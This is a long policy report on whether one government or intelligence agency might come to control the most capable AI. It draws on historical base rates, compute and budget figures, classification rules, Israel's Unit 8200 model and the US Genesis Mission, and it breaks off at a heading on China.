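# Concentration of advanced AI in a single government or intelligence agency

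## What would it mean for one agency to hold the most capable AI?

Advanced AI would be concentrated in a single government or intelligence agency if one state body built, took over or held the first transformative AI systems without the public, the legislature or other states knowing what it had. Essayists and researchers have written about this possibility since at least 2013, at first as speculation about a distant future. It is now a practical matter because private companies build systems that armed forces and intelligence services want to use, and the governments of the countries where those companies operate have considerable legal power over them.

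### Basic terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy, science and military power would be comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Because the term is defined by effects, a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as an AI system at least as good as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly surpasses the best humans at all cognitive work.

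Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary widely. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) sets the threshold at human-level performance in every cognitive domain. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman gave a looser definition to a US Senate committee, calling AGI "a weakly defined term" and describing a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields (*Testimony of Sam Altman*, 2025). An agency and a legislature could therefore disagree in good faith about whether AGI already exists, and a reporting duty that began "when AGI arrives" would have no clear trigger.

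A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by running a program that adjusts an enormous set of internal numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, counted in operations (FLOP) or in chips. A thief can copy weights onto ordinary storage devices, but compute is much harder to move or hide because it sits in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity.

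### Three things one body might control

"Holding" an AI system can mean deciding what gets trained, being able to run the strongest version without restrictions, or knowing that the system exists. These often go together, but they do not have to.

For now, companies make most decisions about training AI. A state project is an AI development effort in which a government makes at least half of the important development and deployment decisions, whoever employs the staff. A company with private shareholders could therefore house a state project, but a ministry does not run one just by buying a hundred thousand software licences. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over a single national project's key decisions, particularly those about training new models and expanding what a system has permission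 to do. A government could control decisions about permissions and leave training decisions to a company.

Privileged access means being able to use a model, or a less restricted version of one, that others cannot get or get only later. Developers usually restrict a model before they release it, for instance by training it to refuse help with cyberattacks. An agency with an unrestricted version may therefore have a far more useful tool than the public does, even if both products have the same name.

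An outside group's disclosure lag is the time between when a capability first exists and when that group learns of it. An allied intelligence service might learn of a new model within weeks, while voters in the country that built it might not learn of it for years.

An intelligence agency that secretly copied a company's weights could run the model with few people knowing, but it would have no say over what the company trained next, and its copy would go out of date. A president who openly took charge of the same company would have full control of training, but not in secret. In November 2025 Altman suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure, according to AFP's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025). A government that only rented such data centres to companies could refuse them the machines but would not decide what they trained. Accountability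 is weakest where one body can run the model, controls training and owns the hardware, since nobody can object to a training run, or to the use of a model, without knowing about it.

### Four routes

A state body could come to hold the most capable AI in four ways:

- It builds the system itself, with its own researchers and compute.
- It takes over a company through nationalisation, which means a government taking ownership of the company, or legal control that amounts to it.
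- It obtains privileged access to a model that a company continues to own and develop.
- It steals the weights or the research secrets, by hacking or through insiders.

The US government already has some access to company models. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI was making products for US intelligence and military customers. Such a contract is evidence of a commercial relationship, but an agency would have privileged access only if it received something other customers don't, such as an earlier or less restricted version of a model.

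Theft has a clear precedent in the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts how spies inside the project passed on information about the plutonium bomb design and about enriching fissile material. The recipients still had to build reactors and factories, whereas someone who steals model weights needs only enough chips to run them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the sweeping claim that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Even if that is right, the Party could have informants on the staff and still be far from obtaining the weights.

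The routes can also be combined. Levin and Maas pointed out that a state could run a crash programme for AGI by secretly supporting private companies and spreading the work across many locations, rather than gathering its scientists at a remote government site as the Manhattan Project did. Keeping such a programme secret looks harder now. Barnett and Scher (2025) are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they note that frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, and infer that states can probably see a good deal of each other's projects under present conditions, though this could change.

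### Which part of the state

The same AI model would give different powers to different government agencies, and different people could check how each agency used it. Signals-intelligence agencies come up most often in discussions of secret AI. These agencies, such as the American National Security Agency (NSA) and the British GCHQ, intercept communications and break into foreign networks.

| Holder | Relevant powers | Main overseers |
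|---|---|---|
| US president | Commands the armed forces, directs executive agencies, sets most classification rules | Congress, courts, voters |
| Defence ministry | Troops, weapons, a large procurement budget | Head of government, legislative committees for defence and spending |
| NSA | Interception, hacking of foreign networks, protection of government systems | Secretary of defence, director of national intelligence, congressional intelligence committees, a surveillance court that sits in secret |
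| GCHQ | Similar to the NSA | Foreign secretary, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
| Legislature | Money, legislation, inquiries | Voters, courts |

A signals intelligence agency commands no troops and has no general power of arrest, but it is skilled at breaking into other people's networks, which is also the skill needed to steal a model. It has few overseers, and they mostly cannot speak publicly about its work. A president has much broader authority and can order the NSA and the defence department to work together. A legislature would rarely operate a model itself and matters mainly as the body that should know what the others have.

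Not every country has these divisions. Israel's main signals-intelligence organisation, Unit 8200, is part of the army. In China the Communist Party directs both the armed forces and the security services, and the national legislature does not act as an independent check on either.

Existing checks also rely on human officials and soldiers to carry out the government's work. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher warns that if a country automates its military and executive branch without updating its checks and balances, its leaders may gain a degree of power that citizens could never take back. He proposes modernising these institutions and the checks on them at the same time, since he also regards the race with China as existential.

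### Classification and compartments

In the United States, an executive order sets three levels of classification (confidential, secret and top secret) according to how much damage disclosure could do to national security. To see classified information, an official needs clearance for its level and a "need to know" the particular matter. Agencies put their most sensitive work in compartmented programmes, which are known only to people individually admitted to them. Even a general with top secret clearance may not know about a programme run from the same building. Agencies will not acknowledge that some of these programmes exist.

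Legislators face the same barrier. The US defence department normally reports such work, which it calls "special access programs", to the defence committees of Congress. The secretary of defence can waive this requirement for some programs and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit notice of covert action abroad to eight congressional leaders. An administration could then truthfully say it had informed Congress, even though the few members who knew could not consult their colleagues or ask an outside expert what a model's test results meant.

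An agency can keep secrets from its own government as much as from an enemy. The Manhattan Project's leaders prioritized avoiding domestic political oversight over preventing espionage, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*.

Classification ordinarily covers information that the government owns, controls or pays someone to produce, so a company's own research falls outside it by default. There are exceptions. In *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015), Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, cited one of them, a laser method of enriching uranium called SILEX, as a precedent for classifying privately developed knowledge that carries mass risk to human life. That precedent rests on nuclear law, which does not cover AI models as such. A government contract is simpler, because work that an agency pays for can go straight into a classified compartment.

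### Why an early lead might grow

Progress in AI depends on compute and on researchers who design experiments, write code and interpret results. Automated AI research means AI systems doing that work. Human researchers need years of education, but a developer can start another copy of a model as soon as it has chips available. If one group gets a model that is good at AI research a few months before anyone else, it can run thousands of copies to help build the next model, which will be even better at research. A rival that starts the same process three months later may by then be further behind, because the leader's pace of improvement rose first. The extreme version is an intelligence explosion, in which AGI quickly improves itself to superintelligence. Chip shortages, slow experiments and increasingly difficult problems could all weaken the effect.

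The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his review of the book, Brundage highlights the argument that a single project might get far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals globally, whatever they were.

Readers of Bostrom's book tested the argument with rough numbers in the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). By one estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, added that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a company that became economically dominant was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize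 everyone else's, and he doubted that AI would be an exception unless capabilities jumped rapidly and by surprise. His objection is somewhat weaker when a state agency holds the AI, because the agency starts with a government's resources and already has on its side the authority most able to confiscate a company's assets.

A growing number of competitors would make one agency's lead in AI harder to keep. In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year and that the number of actors attempting it is rising rapidly. If so, one agency could keep a capability to itself only while it stayed ahead of them all.

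### How the idea developed

In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Brian Tomasik (2013), an essayist on long-term risks, considered whether governments would build AI first. He thought powerful militaries were unlikely to let private research continue indefinitely. At some point, he wrote, the US military would confiscate the project from Google or Facebook, if it was not already ahead of them in secret. He allowed for exceptions if AI advanced too suddenly for anyone to react, or if developers hid or moved to a country out of reach. He concluded, less strongly, that governments would ultimately control AI development "or at least partner closely with Google".

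A year later, Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, but would probably start once prestigious scientists believed that superintelligence might be close. A sufficiently advanced project, he wrote, "could then be promptly nationalized". He also thought AI research was difficult to monitor because it required only a personal computer, which is no longer true of frontier training because of the chips it needs. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023) quotes the passage as an example of political naivety in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*. He objects most to the assumption that technology firms stand outside the national security apparatus to begin with. If he is right, a government may never need to seize a project formally.

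Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (early March 2015) covered a blog post in which Altman said he wanted companies to show regulators their current capabilities periodically. He also remarked in passing that governments, once serious about superhuman machine intelligence, were "likely to out-resource any private company".

Levin and Maas turned that intuition into a model five years later. Money can't produce a breakthrough while the basic science is missing. In their example, the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still had no bomb by 1935. Once researchers have divided a problem into well-defined parts that teams can work on in parallel, extra money speeds up the work. Levin and Maas called this stage the runway, and a crash programme that exploits it a sprint. The Manhattan Project and Apollo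 each took about 0.4% of US GDP at their peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. They judged that the private sector effectively could not spend that much, and that only several of the wealthiest states plausibly could.

They doubted that any state had begun a sprint, because a secret American or Chinese one would presumably have set off persistent rumours in such an open research community, and they knew of no credible rumours. That inference was reasonable in 2020 but weakens as laboratories publish less. They also suggested that outsiders watch for signs such as an abrupt nationalistic turn in a government's AI research policy and opaque funding for new partnerships with companies.

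Some writers still expected a state project after powerful commercial models arrived. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that superintelligence was near, and that a government effort would follow, as it had with the atomic bomb. Barnett and Scher also see no credible account of how the present light-touch arrangement stays stable, and expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues the opposite, citing electricity, steel, explosives, computing and the internet, which armed forces depend on even though the state remains mostly a customer. The internet is an awkward example because Tomasik counts its forerunner, the ARPANET, among the US government's own technical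 successes, though a state can evidently create a technology and later become one buyer among many.

Private companies lead the field in 2026, and the largest of them spend more than the sum Levin and Maas thought only a state could raise. Bostrom distinguished the size of the group that engineers a system from the size of the group that controls whether, how and when it is built. Scientists and engineers built the atomic bomb under military command. Engineers at the leading AI companies have already built their models, so a state that wants the most capable one can seek control of it.

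## What does the history of major inventions suggest about who gets there first?

A forecast of whether a government will control the first AGI can start from a base rate, which is how often governments controlled comparable inventions in the past. The most direct attempt to estimate it uses a list of important innovations compiled by Bill Anderson-Samways, an AI policy researcher. The list covers 27.5 innovations from 1886 to 2023 and counts 7.7 of them (28%) as controlled by the US government.

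The study uses roughly the test for a state project, that the state makes at least half of the important decisions, and applies it to the period just before a technology's first success. A joint project with a company or another country can meet the test, but ordinary regulation is not enough. The figure of 7.7 includes a fraction because inventions with several developers can receive partial scores. The electronic digital computer of 1943, for example, scores 0.33. The laser scores 0, and the first synthetic virus, a poliovirus from 2002, scores 1.

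The study gives no margin of error for the 28%. A rough 95% interval, calculated for this report, runs from about 15% to 47%. (Wilson's method for small samples, with n = 27.5, p = 0.28 and z = 1.96, gives 0.307 ± 0.159.) That range is wide enough to fit both the view that government control of AGI is improbable and the view that it is almost as likely as not. The interval is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes random, independent cases and the list is neither random nor complete. It leaves out CRISPR gene editing, which came from university laboratories, and the F-35 fighter, a government programme.

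### War and cost

The US government controlled a larger share of innovations during the two world wars and the Cold War than in other years. It also controlled a larger share of expensive projects. The study counts a project as expensive if its cost, as a share of GDP at the time, would equal more than a billion dollars in today's economy.

| Innovations | Controlled by the US government | Total | Share |
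|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 | 27.5 | 28% |
| War or cold war | 5.37 | 15.5 | 35% |
| Peace | 2.33 | 12 | 19% |
| Billion-dollar projects | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Cheaper projects | 4.7 | 19.5 | 24% |

Since frontier AI is expensive, the study also gives an adjusted figure in which each billion-dollar project counts three times. The government's cases then come to 3 × 3 + 4.7 = 13.7 out of a total of 3 × 8 + 19.5 = 43.5, which raises its share to 31%. The threefold weight is a guess, but it makes little difference, since even a tenfold weight would give only 35%. The small number of expensive projects matters more. If the government had controlled two of the eight instead of three, its share of them would be 25%, almost the same as its share of the cheaper projects.

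A similar adjustment allows for rivalry with China. Using forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, the study puts 56% of the weight on AGI arriving within ten years. It assumes a US–China cold war for that decade and peace in 70% of the years afterwards. With the 35% rate for cold war and the 19% rate for peace, the result is 0.56 × 35% + 0.44 × (0.7 × 19% + 0.3 × 35%), or about 30%. If the first decade is peaceful instead, the result is about 20%.

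The list shows no clear decline in US government control over time, so it doesn't support the idea that the age of large government projects is over. But with so few cases, a decline could easily go undetected. America's share of research spending among seven of the world's largest economies fell from roughly 52% in 1961 to 39% in 2020.

### Two disputed cases

A critic of the study objected to its scores of zero for the aeroplane and the decoding of the human genome. American aircraft makers worked largely for the government during the Second World War, and the US government initiated, directed and largely funded the Human Genome Project. If each counts as a full case, changing one score from zero to one raises the overall figure to 32%, and changing both raises it to 35% (9.7 of 27.5).

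The comparison between war and peace changes much more. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 and the genome project finished in 2003, so both are peacetime cases. Recoding them raises the peacetime share from 19% to 36% (4.33 of 12), slightly above the wartime share. The apparent effect of war therefore depends on two coding decisions.

The aeroplane should score zero on the question of who gets there first. The Wrights had no government affiliation, and the War Department had funded a rival machine by Samuel Langley, which crashed into the Potomac. The complaint about the genome's score is stronger, because foreign laboratories and a private company, Celera, also did part of that work. Half a point may be fairer than a full one, and that change alone would lower the total to 30%.

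More broadly, the critic objected that the list sometimes credits whoever had the original idea and sometimes whoever made it work at scale. The critic argued that AI is already a private invention by the first standard, because Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Frank Rosenblatt devised neural networks with minimal government involvement. In fact, the US Navy funded Rosenblatt's work. The study's author replied that a mixture of stages is reasonable because nobody knows whether the decisive step towards AGI will be a scientific breakthrough, massive scaling or a combination of existing methods. That is a fair defence of using the list at all, but it also means that the 28% averages over two different questions, and today's AI companies are mainly working on scaling.

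### Government staff and contractors

Government employees completed 6.04 of the study's 27.5 innovations, or 22%. Contractors completed another 1.67 under government control, which is 6% of all the innovations and 22% of the 7.71 that were government-controlled.

A government whose own employees finish a system may be the only party able to produce it, whereas a contractor that builds one keeps the skills and perhaps the intellectual property. The distinction between employees and contractors is blurry, however. The study treats the University of Pennsylvania team that built the ENIAC computer under a military contract as academics, but it treats people on the Manhattan Project as government employees despite their other affiliations. The University of California ran the project's Los Alamos laboratory, and the chemical company DuPont built its plutonium plant at Hanford. If the bomb counts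 as one full case and is reclassified as contractor work, the contractors' share of government-controlled cases rises from 22% to 35%.

### A second count

Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, went back to the historical record with 35 innovations, all developed in the United States. They used a stricter definition, under which the government must decide when development starts and stops and must also acquire the finished system. The government's share then depends heavily on which past technologies AI most resembles:

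- 23% of historically significant AI developments
- 40% of general-purpose technologies, which spread across the whole economy
- 57% of dual-use technologies, which have both beneficial and harmful uses
- 63% of ambitious projects that a scientific field deliberately set out to complete
- 78% of megaprojects, which cost more than 0.1% of US GDP

Frontier AI plausibly belongs in all five groups. Weighting them equally gives 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. That is about double the earlier base rate, although the two counts use different definitions and different cases.

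Anderson-Samways and Delaney then held a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy, some of whom had worked for the defence department or the CIA. They considered an AI system that would make leading research teams' progress on algorithms ten times faster. Participants gave an average probability of 34% that a government-led project builds and acquires this system, assuming it first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%.

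Eight of the eleven workshop participants raised their estimates after seeing the historical figures, but mostly by small amounts, and they ended well below the 59% that equal weighting gives. Four expected the government to leave the lead to private companies. Another four thought the system might arrive before a slow-moving government could organise a project. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after someone else had built it, which would not count as government-led. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%, so the workshop hardly narrowed the range left by the small historical sample.

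### Is AI like the atomic bomb?

People who expect a state project often have the atomic bomb in mind. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) describes the comparison as now ubiquitous in government rhetoric and policy debate. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

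AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons without a government being the first to develop it. Whether a government gets there first depends less on how dangerous the technology is than on who funds it, who buys it and who has the scarce materials.

The US government paid for the atomic bomb and was its only customer, so no company in 1942 could have financed a plutonium plant through commercial sales. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that commercial uses have driven AI development so far. A company can sell access to one model to millions of customers, so it has a reason to build the model without a government order and can use the revenue to help fund the next one.

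The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 helped keep private companies out of the nuclear business by giving a new federal commission ownership of all fissionable material and the related technical information. Congress could try something similar with AI, but it would have to take property from companies that have shareholders, customers and lobbyists. In 1946 there was no large private nuclear industry to take over.

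AI resembles nuclear weapons more closely in its need for scarce inputs. Vermeer notes that both technologies require rare expertise and equipment, and that the United States already restricts exports of the chips needed to train frontier models. Chips are also physical objects, so a government can count them much as it counts enriched uranium. But private companies already own huge numbers of chips, whereas the wartime US government had to produce its own fissile material. The finished products differ more, because model weights are easy to copy. American export controls failed to stop the spread of encryption software, and Vermeer warns against relying on similar controls for weights.

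The United States built the first atomic bomb, and some American policymakers expected their monopoly to last indefinitely, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Vermeer suspects that sole ownership of frontier AI would be just as unrealistic. After 1949, however, the bomb spread slowly. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have it by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired it. A few states might therefore keep a dangerous technology to themselves for decades if its key materials stay hard to obtain.

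The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI differs fundamentally from nuclear weapons because it is a general-purpose technology. They are arguing against nuclear-style regulation, but the same point bears on who builds AI first. In the second historical count, the government led 40% of general-purpose technologies and 78% of megaprojects. Frontier AI has the budget of a megaproject but the customers of a general-purpose technology. The figure for general-purpose technologies seems the better guide as long as private investors keep funding AI. If they stopped before AGI arrived, a government might be the only party able to continue, and the atomic bomb would become a better precedent.

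Other writers look at what happens after a technology is invented, and their arguments don't require the state to be the inventor. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, argues that states have kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing powerful technologies, including missiles and supercomputers. Private firms such as Cray built supercomputers, for example, and government weapons laboratories were among the first customers. *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, a historical study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicts that the state's inclination and capacity to control AI will grow.

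Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful on one point, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies decide when to release models that could eventually contribute to harming millions of people. Some other nuclear-armed states require more than one person to authorise a launch. A state AI project without a similar rule could still leave the decision about a model to one person, a president instead of a chief executive.

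### Intelligence agencies and other countries

The 28% covers every part of the US government, from the army to civilian health agencies, and does not measure control by an intelligence agency. Workshop participants gave a closer estimate, a 46% chance of military or intelligence control if a government-led project succeeded. Multiplying that by their 34% gives roughly 16%, a calculation Anderson-Samways and Delaney did not make. The 16% still combines the defence department with the intelligence agencies, some of which belong to it, so the chance of an agency such as the NSA being the main decision-maker must be lower. The military and intelligence services had a higher share in the historical cases, averaging 77% of government-led projects across the five groups, but the researchers had not yet calculated this at the time of the workshop.

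Any such count may also understate the share of inventions made by intelligence agencies, because historians can list only the inventions they know about and these agencies have strong reasons to conceal theirs. For example, mathematicians at GCHQ devised public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, years before academics published it. A list drawn up before the British government acknowledged this would have credited the academics. Nobody outside the agencies can estimate how large any undercount is.

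The figures also don't apply to other countries. The base-rate study counts only control by the US government, and the second count excludes technologies developed elsewhere. A Soviet list would have shown state control of almost everything, because the state owned the labs and factories. China is harder to classify, since private companies build many of its leading models under a ruling party with extensive power over them. Anyone making a British or Israeli count would have to decide how to treat joint work with American agencies and companies.

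## Does any state agency have the means to build frontier AI itself?

There is no public evidence that any intelligence agency has trained a frontier model. Training one takes chips, electricity, money, researchers and data. A rich state could probably gather enough of these for a national project. But companies own most of the chips, and the ordinary budgets of intelligence agencies are small compared with what those companies spend.

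### Chips and electricity

As recently as 2019, the US government owned the world's leading AI computer, Summit, which had 27,648 AI chips and was housed at the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge laboratory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on about 500 such machines. Between 2019 and 2025, companies' share of the machines' total performance rose from under 40% to about 80%, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The public share includes machines owned by universities, so the share owned by governments alone is smaller.

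In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, and it needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much electricity as 250,000 American households use. The largest known public-sector machine, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, had 22% of Colossus's performance. The gap was growing, since the performance of the leading company machines increased 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public-sector ones 1.9-fold.

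But a state needs only one large machine to train a frontier model, so its share of the world total can mislead. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. By that measure, El Capitan had roughly twice what the biggest run of its day required (0.22 × 10 = 2.2). On paper, the US government could have trained a frontier model in early 2025 by diverting El Capitan from weapons research for some months. This rough calculation omits the many experiments that precede a final run. The opportunity may also have passed, because the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

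The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing. Pilz and colleagues think governments publish more about their machines than companies do, which would make the true private share even higher. That assumption is reasonable for science laboratories but not for intelligence agencies, which have no reason to announce a new computer.

A newer count by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, covers chips instead of whole machines. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% includes chips owned by other companies, such as xAI, so governments own less than that.

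### Money

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American intelligence agencies, requested $81.9 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, according to its *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is about nine times the intelligence request, and the average of $181 billion per company is more than twice the request.

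The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives a total of $50 billion for the armed forces' separate intelligence budget. Adding it brings the ratio down to 5.5. Some of the companies' money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the intelligence budget also has to cover satellites, salaries and human spies. If the agencies set aside a tenth of the $81.9 billion for AI, they would have $8.2 billion, a little more than the hardware cost of Colossus. That would have bought one frontier-scale machine in early 2025, but the agencies could not have kept up for long, because the hardware cost of the leading machines has nearly doubled every year.

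Congress could give a national project far more money than the agencies have now. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) calculates what such a project could buy. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today. NASA's total budget peaked at about 0.8% of GDP during the Apollo programme, which would be about $244 billion a year today.

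Berg and Ho assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, a fifth of it on costs other than hardware. The chips this would buy, running for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Their second method pools the AI chips that American buyers would acquire anyway on existing trends. That gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline estimate is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times larger than any before mid-2025. It would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply that much.

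The estimate assumes strong political support and a steady supply of chips, which a war over Taiwan could interrupt. Engineers also need time to test each increase in scale, however much money they have. The 2027 date assumed that spending began around 2025. Congress has not publicly funded anything of this size, so the same project would now finish later.

Private investment now exceeds both historical benchmarks. Epoch AI found that spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. An Apollo-sized programme would be a little over half of that. A government that wanted a clear lead would probably have to use chips that companies already own or have ordered. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's existing compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. The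 power to redirect private chips is therefore at least as important as a large appropriation.

### What intelligence agencies have built

The fullest public account of an intelligence agency training its own large language model is *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, an investigation of Israel's Unit 8200 by +972 Magazine with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the army formed a team to adapt the technology. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it install the model on an internal offline system. Existing models also handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects that the unit listens to.

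The team made little progress until the Gaza war began in October 2023 and AI specialists from technology companies joined it as reservists. One security source told +972 Magazine that the reservists brought knowledge previously "accessible only to a very exclusive group of companies worldwide". The unit then trained a model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepted Palestinian conversations. The model was still being trained in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had started using it. Most countries could not recruit this way. An American agency has to compete for such specialists with companies that pay far more than the government does.

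Unit 8200 had data that no company could get, since transcripts of casual conversation in Palestinian Arabic hardly exist online. But the unit's 100 billion words are a small amount by frontier standards. Meta said it trained Llama 3, an open model released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Even at three tokens per Arabic word, the unit's text comes to 300 billion tokens, about 2% of Llama 3's total. The Israeli model is therefore specialised and well short of the frontier. An agency can still gain considerable power from such models. Intelligence sources said that the smaller language models Unit 8200 already uses, combined with mass surveillance, had significantly increased arrests in the West Bank.

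The investigation also mentions a CIA tool similar to ChatGPT for analysing open-source information, and language models that British agencies are developing. Neither appears to be a frontier project.

More often, agencies run a company's model on a secure network. In May 2024, Microsoft said it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud cut off from the internet for American intelligence agencies. The Israeli army also used OpenAI's technology, which it bought through Microsoft's cloud service. An agency with a model on a secure network can give it secret documents. It may also train the model a little further on its own data, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. Neither step gives the agency the staff or the compute to build the next model.

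### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is the US government's main public programme for AI in science. Under the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the programme is to train scientific foundation models (broadly trained models that others adapt to particular tasks) on federal datasets and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Tech Policy Press reported that the order calls for "domain-specific" foundation models and names six priority fields, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

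The Department of Energy runs the programme and has a large scientific workforce at its 17 national laboratories. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) puts the department's scientists, engineers and technical staff at about 40,000, counting private-sector specialists. Few of these people are likely to have trained a frontier model.

The government had committed more than $5 billion by July 2026, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). That is 0.7% of the four companies' planned spending for the year. The money was also spread over 297 first-year projects by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not superintelligence.

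The first new Genesis supercomputer, Lux, opened to scientists in November 2026 with just over 4,000 AI chips (TechRadar, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). Genesis gets half of its time, for work such as designing fusion plants and forecasting river flows. Argonne National Laboratory is due to get a much larger system, Solstice, with 100,000 chips (HotHardware, *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*). In July 2026 Argonne also asked industry to help it build a national centre on the same scale, and it wants private investors to finance the first phase, which would cost at least $6 billion (Smith 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). A machine with 100,000 chips would have half as many as Colossus had in early 2025, although newer chips are faster.

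Genesis therefore depends heavily on companies. Its head, the energy department's under secretary Darío Gil, has formed a partnership with Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the faster research he promises will need Silicon Valley's large computers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). Partners had contributed $2.5 billion in computing and technology by the end of the first year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the programme.

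Jamison reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, will focus on classified AI development and advanced model capabilities under Genesis. This part of Genesis is harder to judge from outside than the rest. The NNSA's laboratories include Livermore, and it has long experience of secret work. Among the American state bodies whose computers are publicly known, it is the best equipped to train a large model of its own.

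| Programme | What the state does | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200's language model | Trains a model on intercepted and other Arabic text | Specialised training |
| Company models on classified networks | Runs models that companies trained | Use, sometimes adaptation |
| Argonne's service for researchers | Runs open models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its own AuroraGPT | Mostly use |
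| Genesis Mission, open part | Funds research projects and scientific models | Specialised training, adaptation and use |
| Genesis Mission, NNSA part | Develops AI for nuclear security | Classified |

None of the programmes with public details amounts to training a frontier model. The entry on Argonne is based on MeriTalk's *DOE’s Argonne Lab Debuts AI Inference Service for Researchers*.

### China

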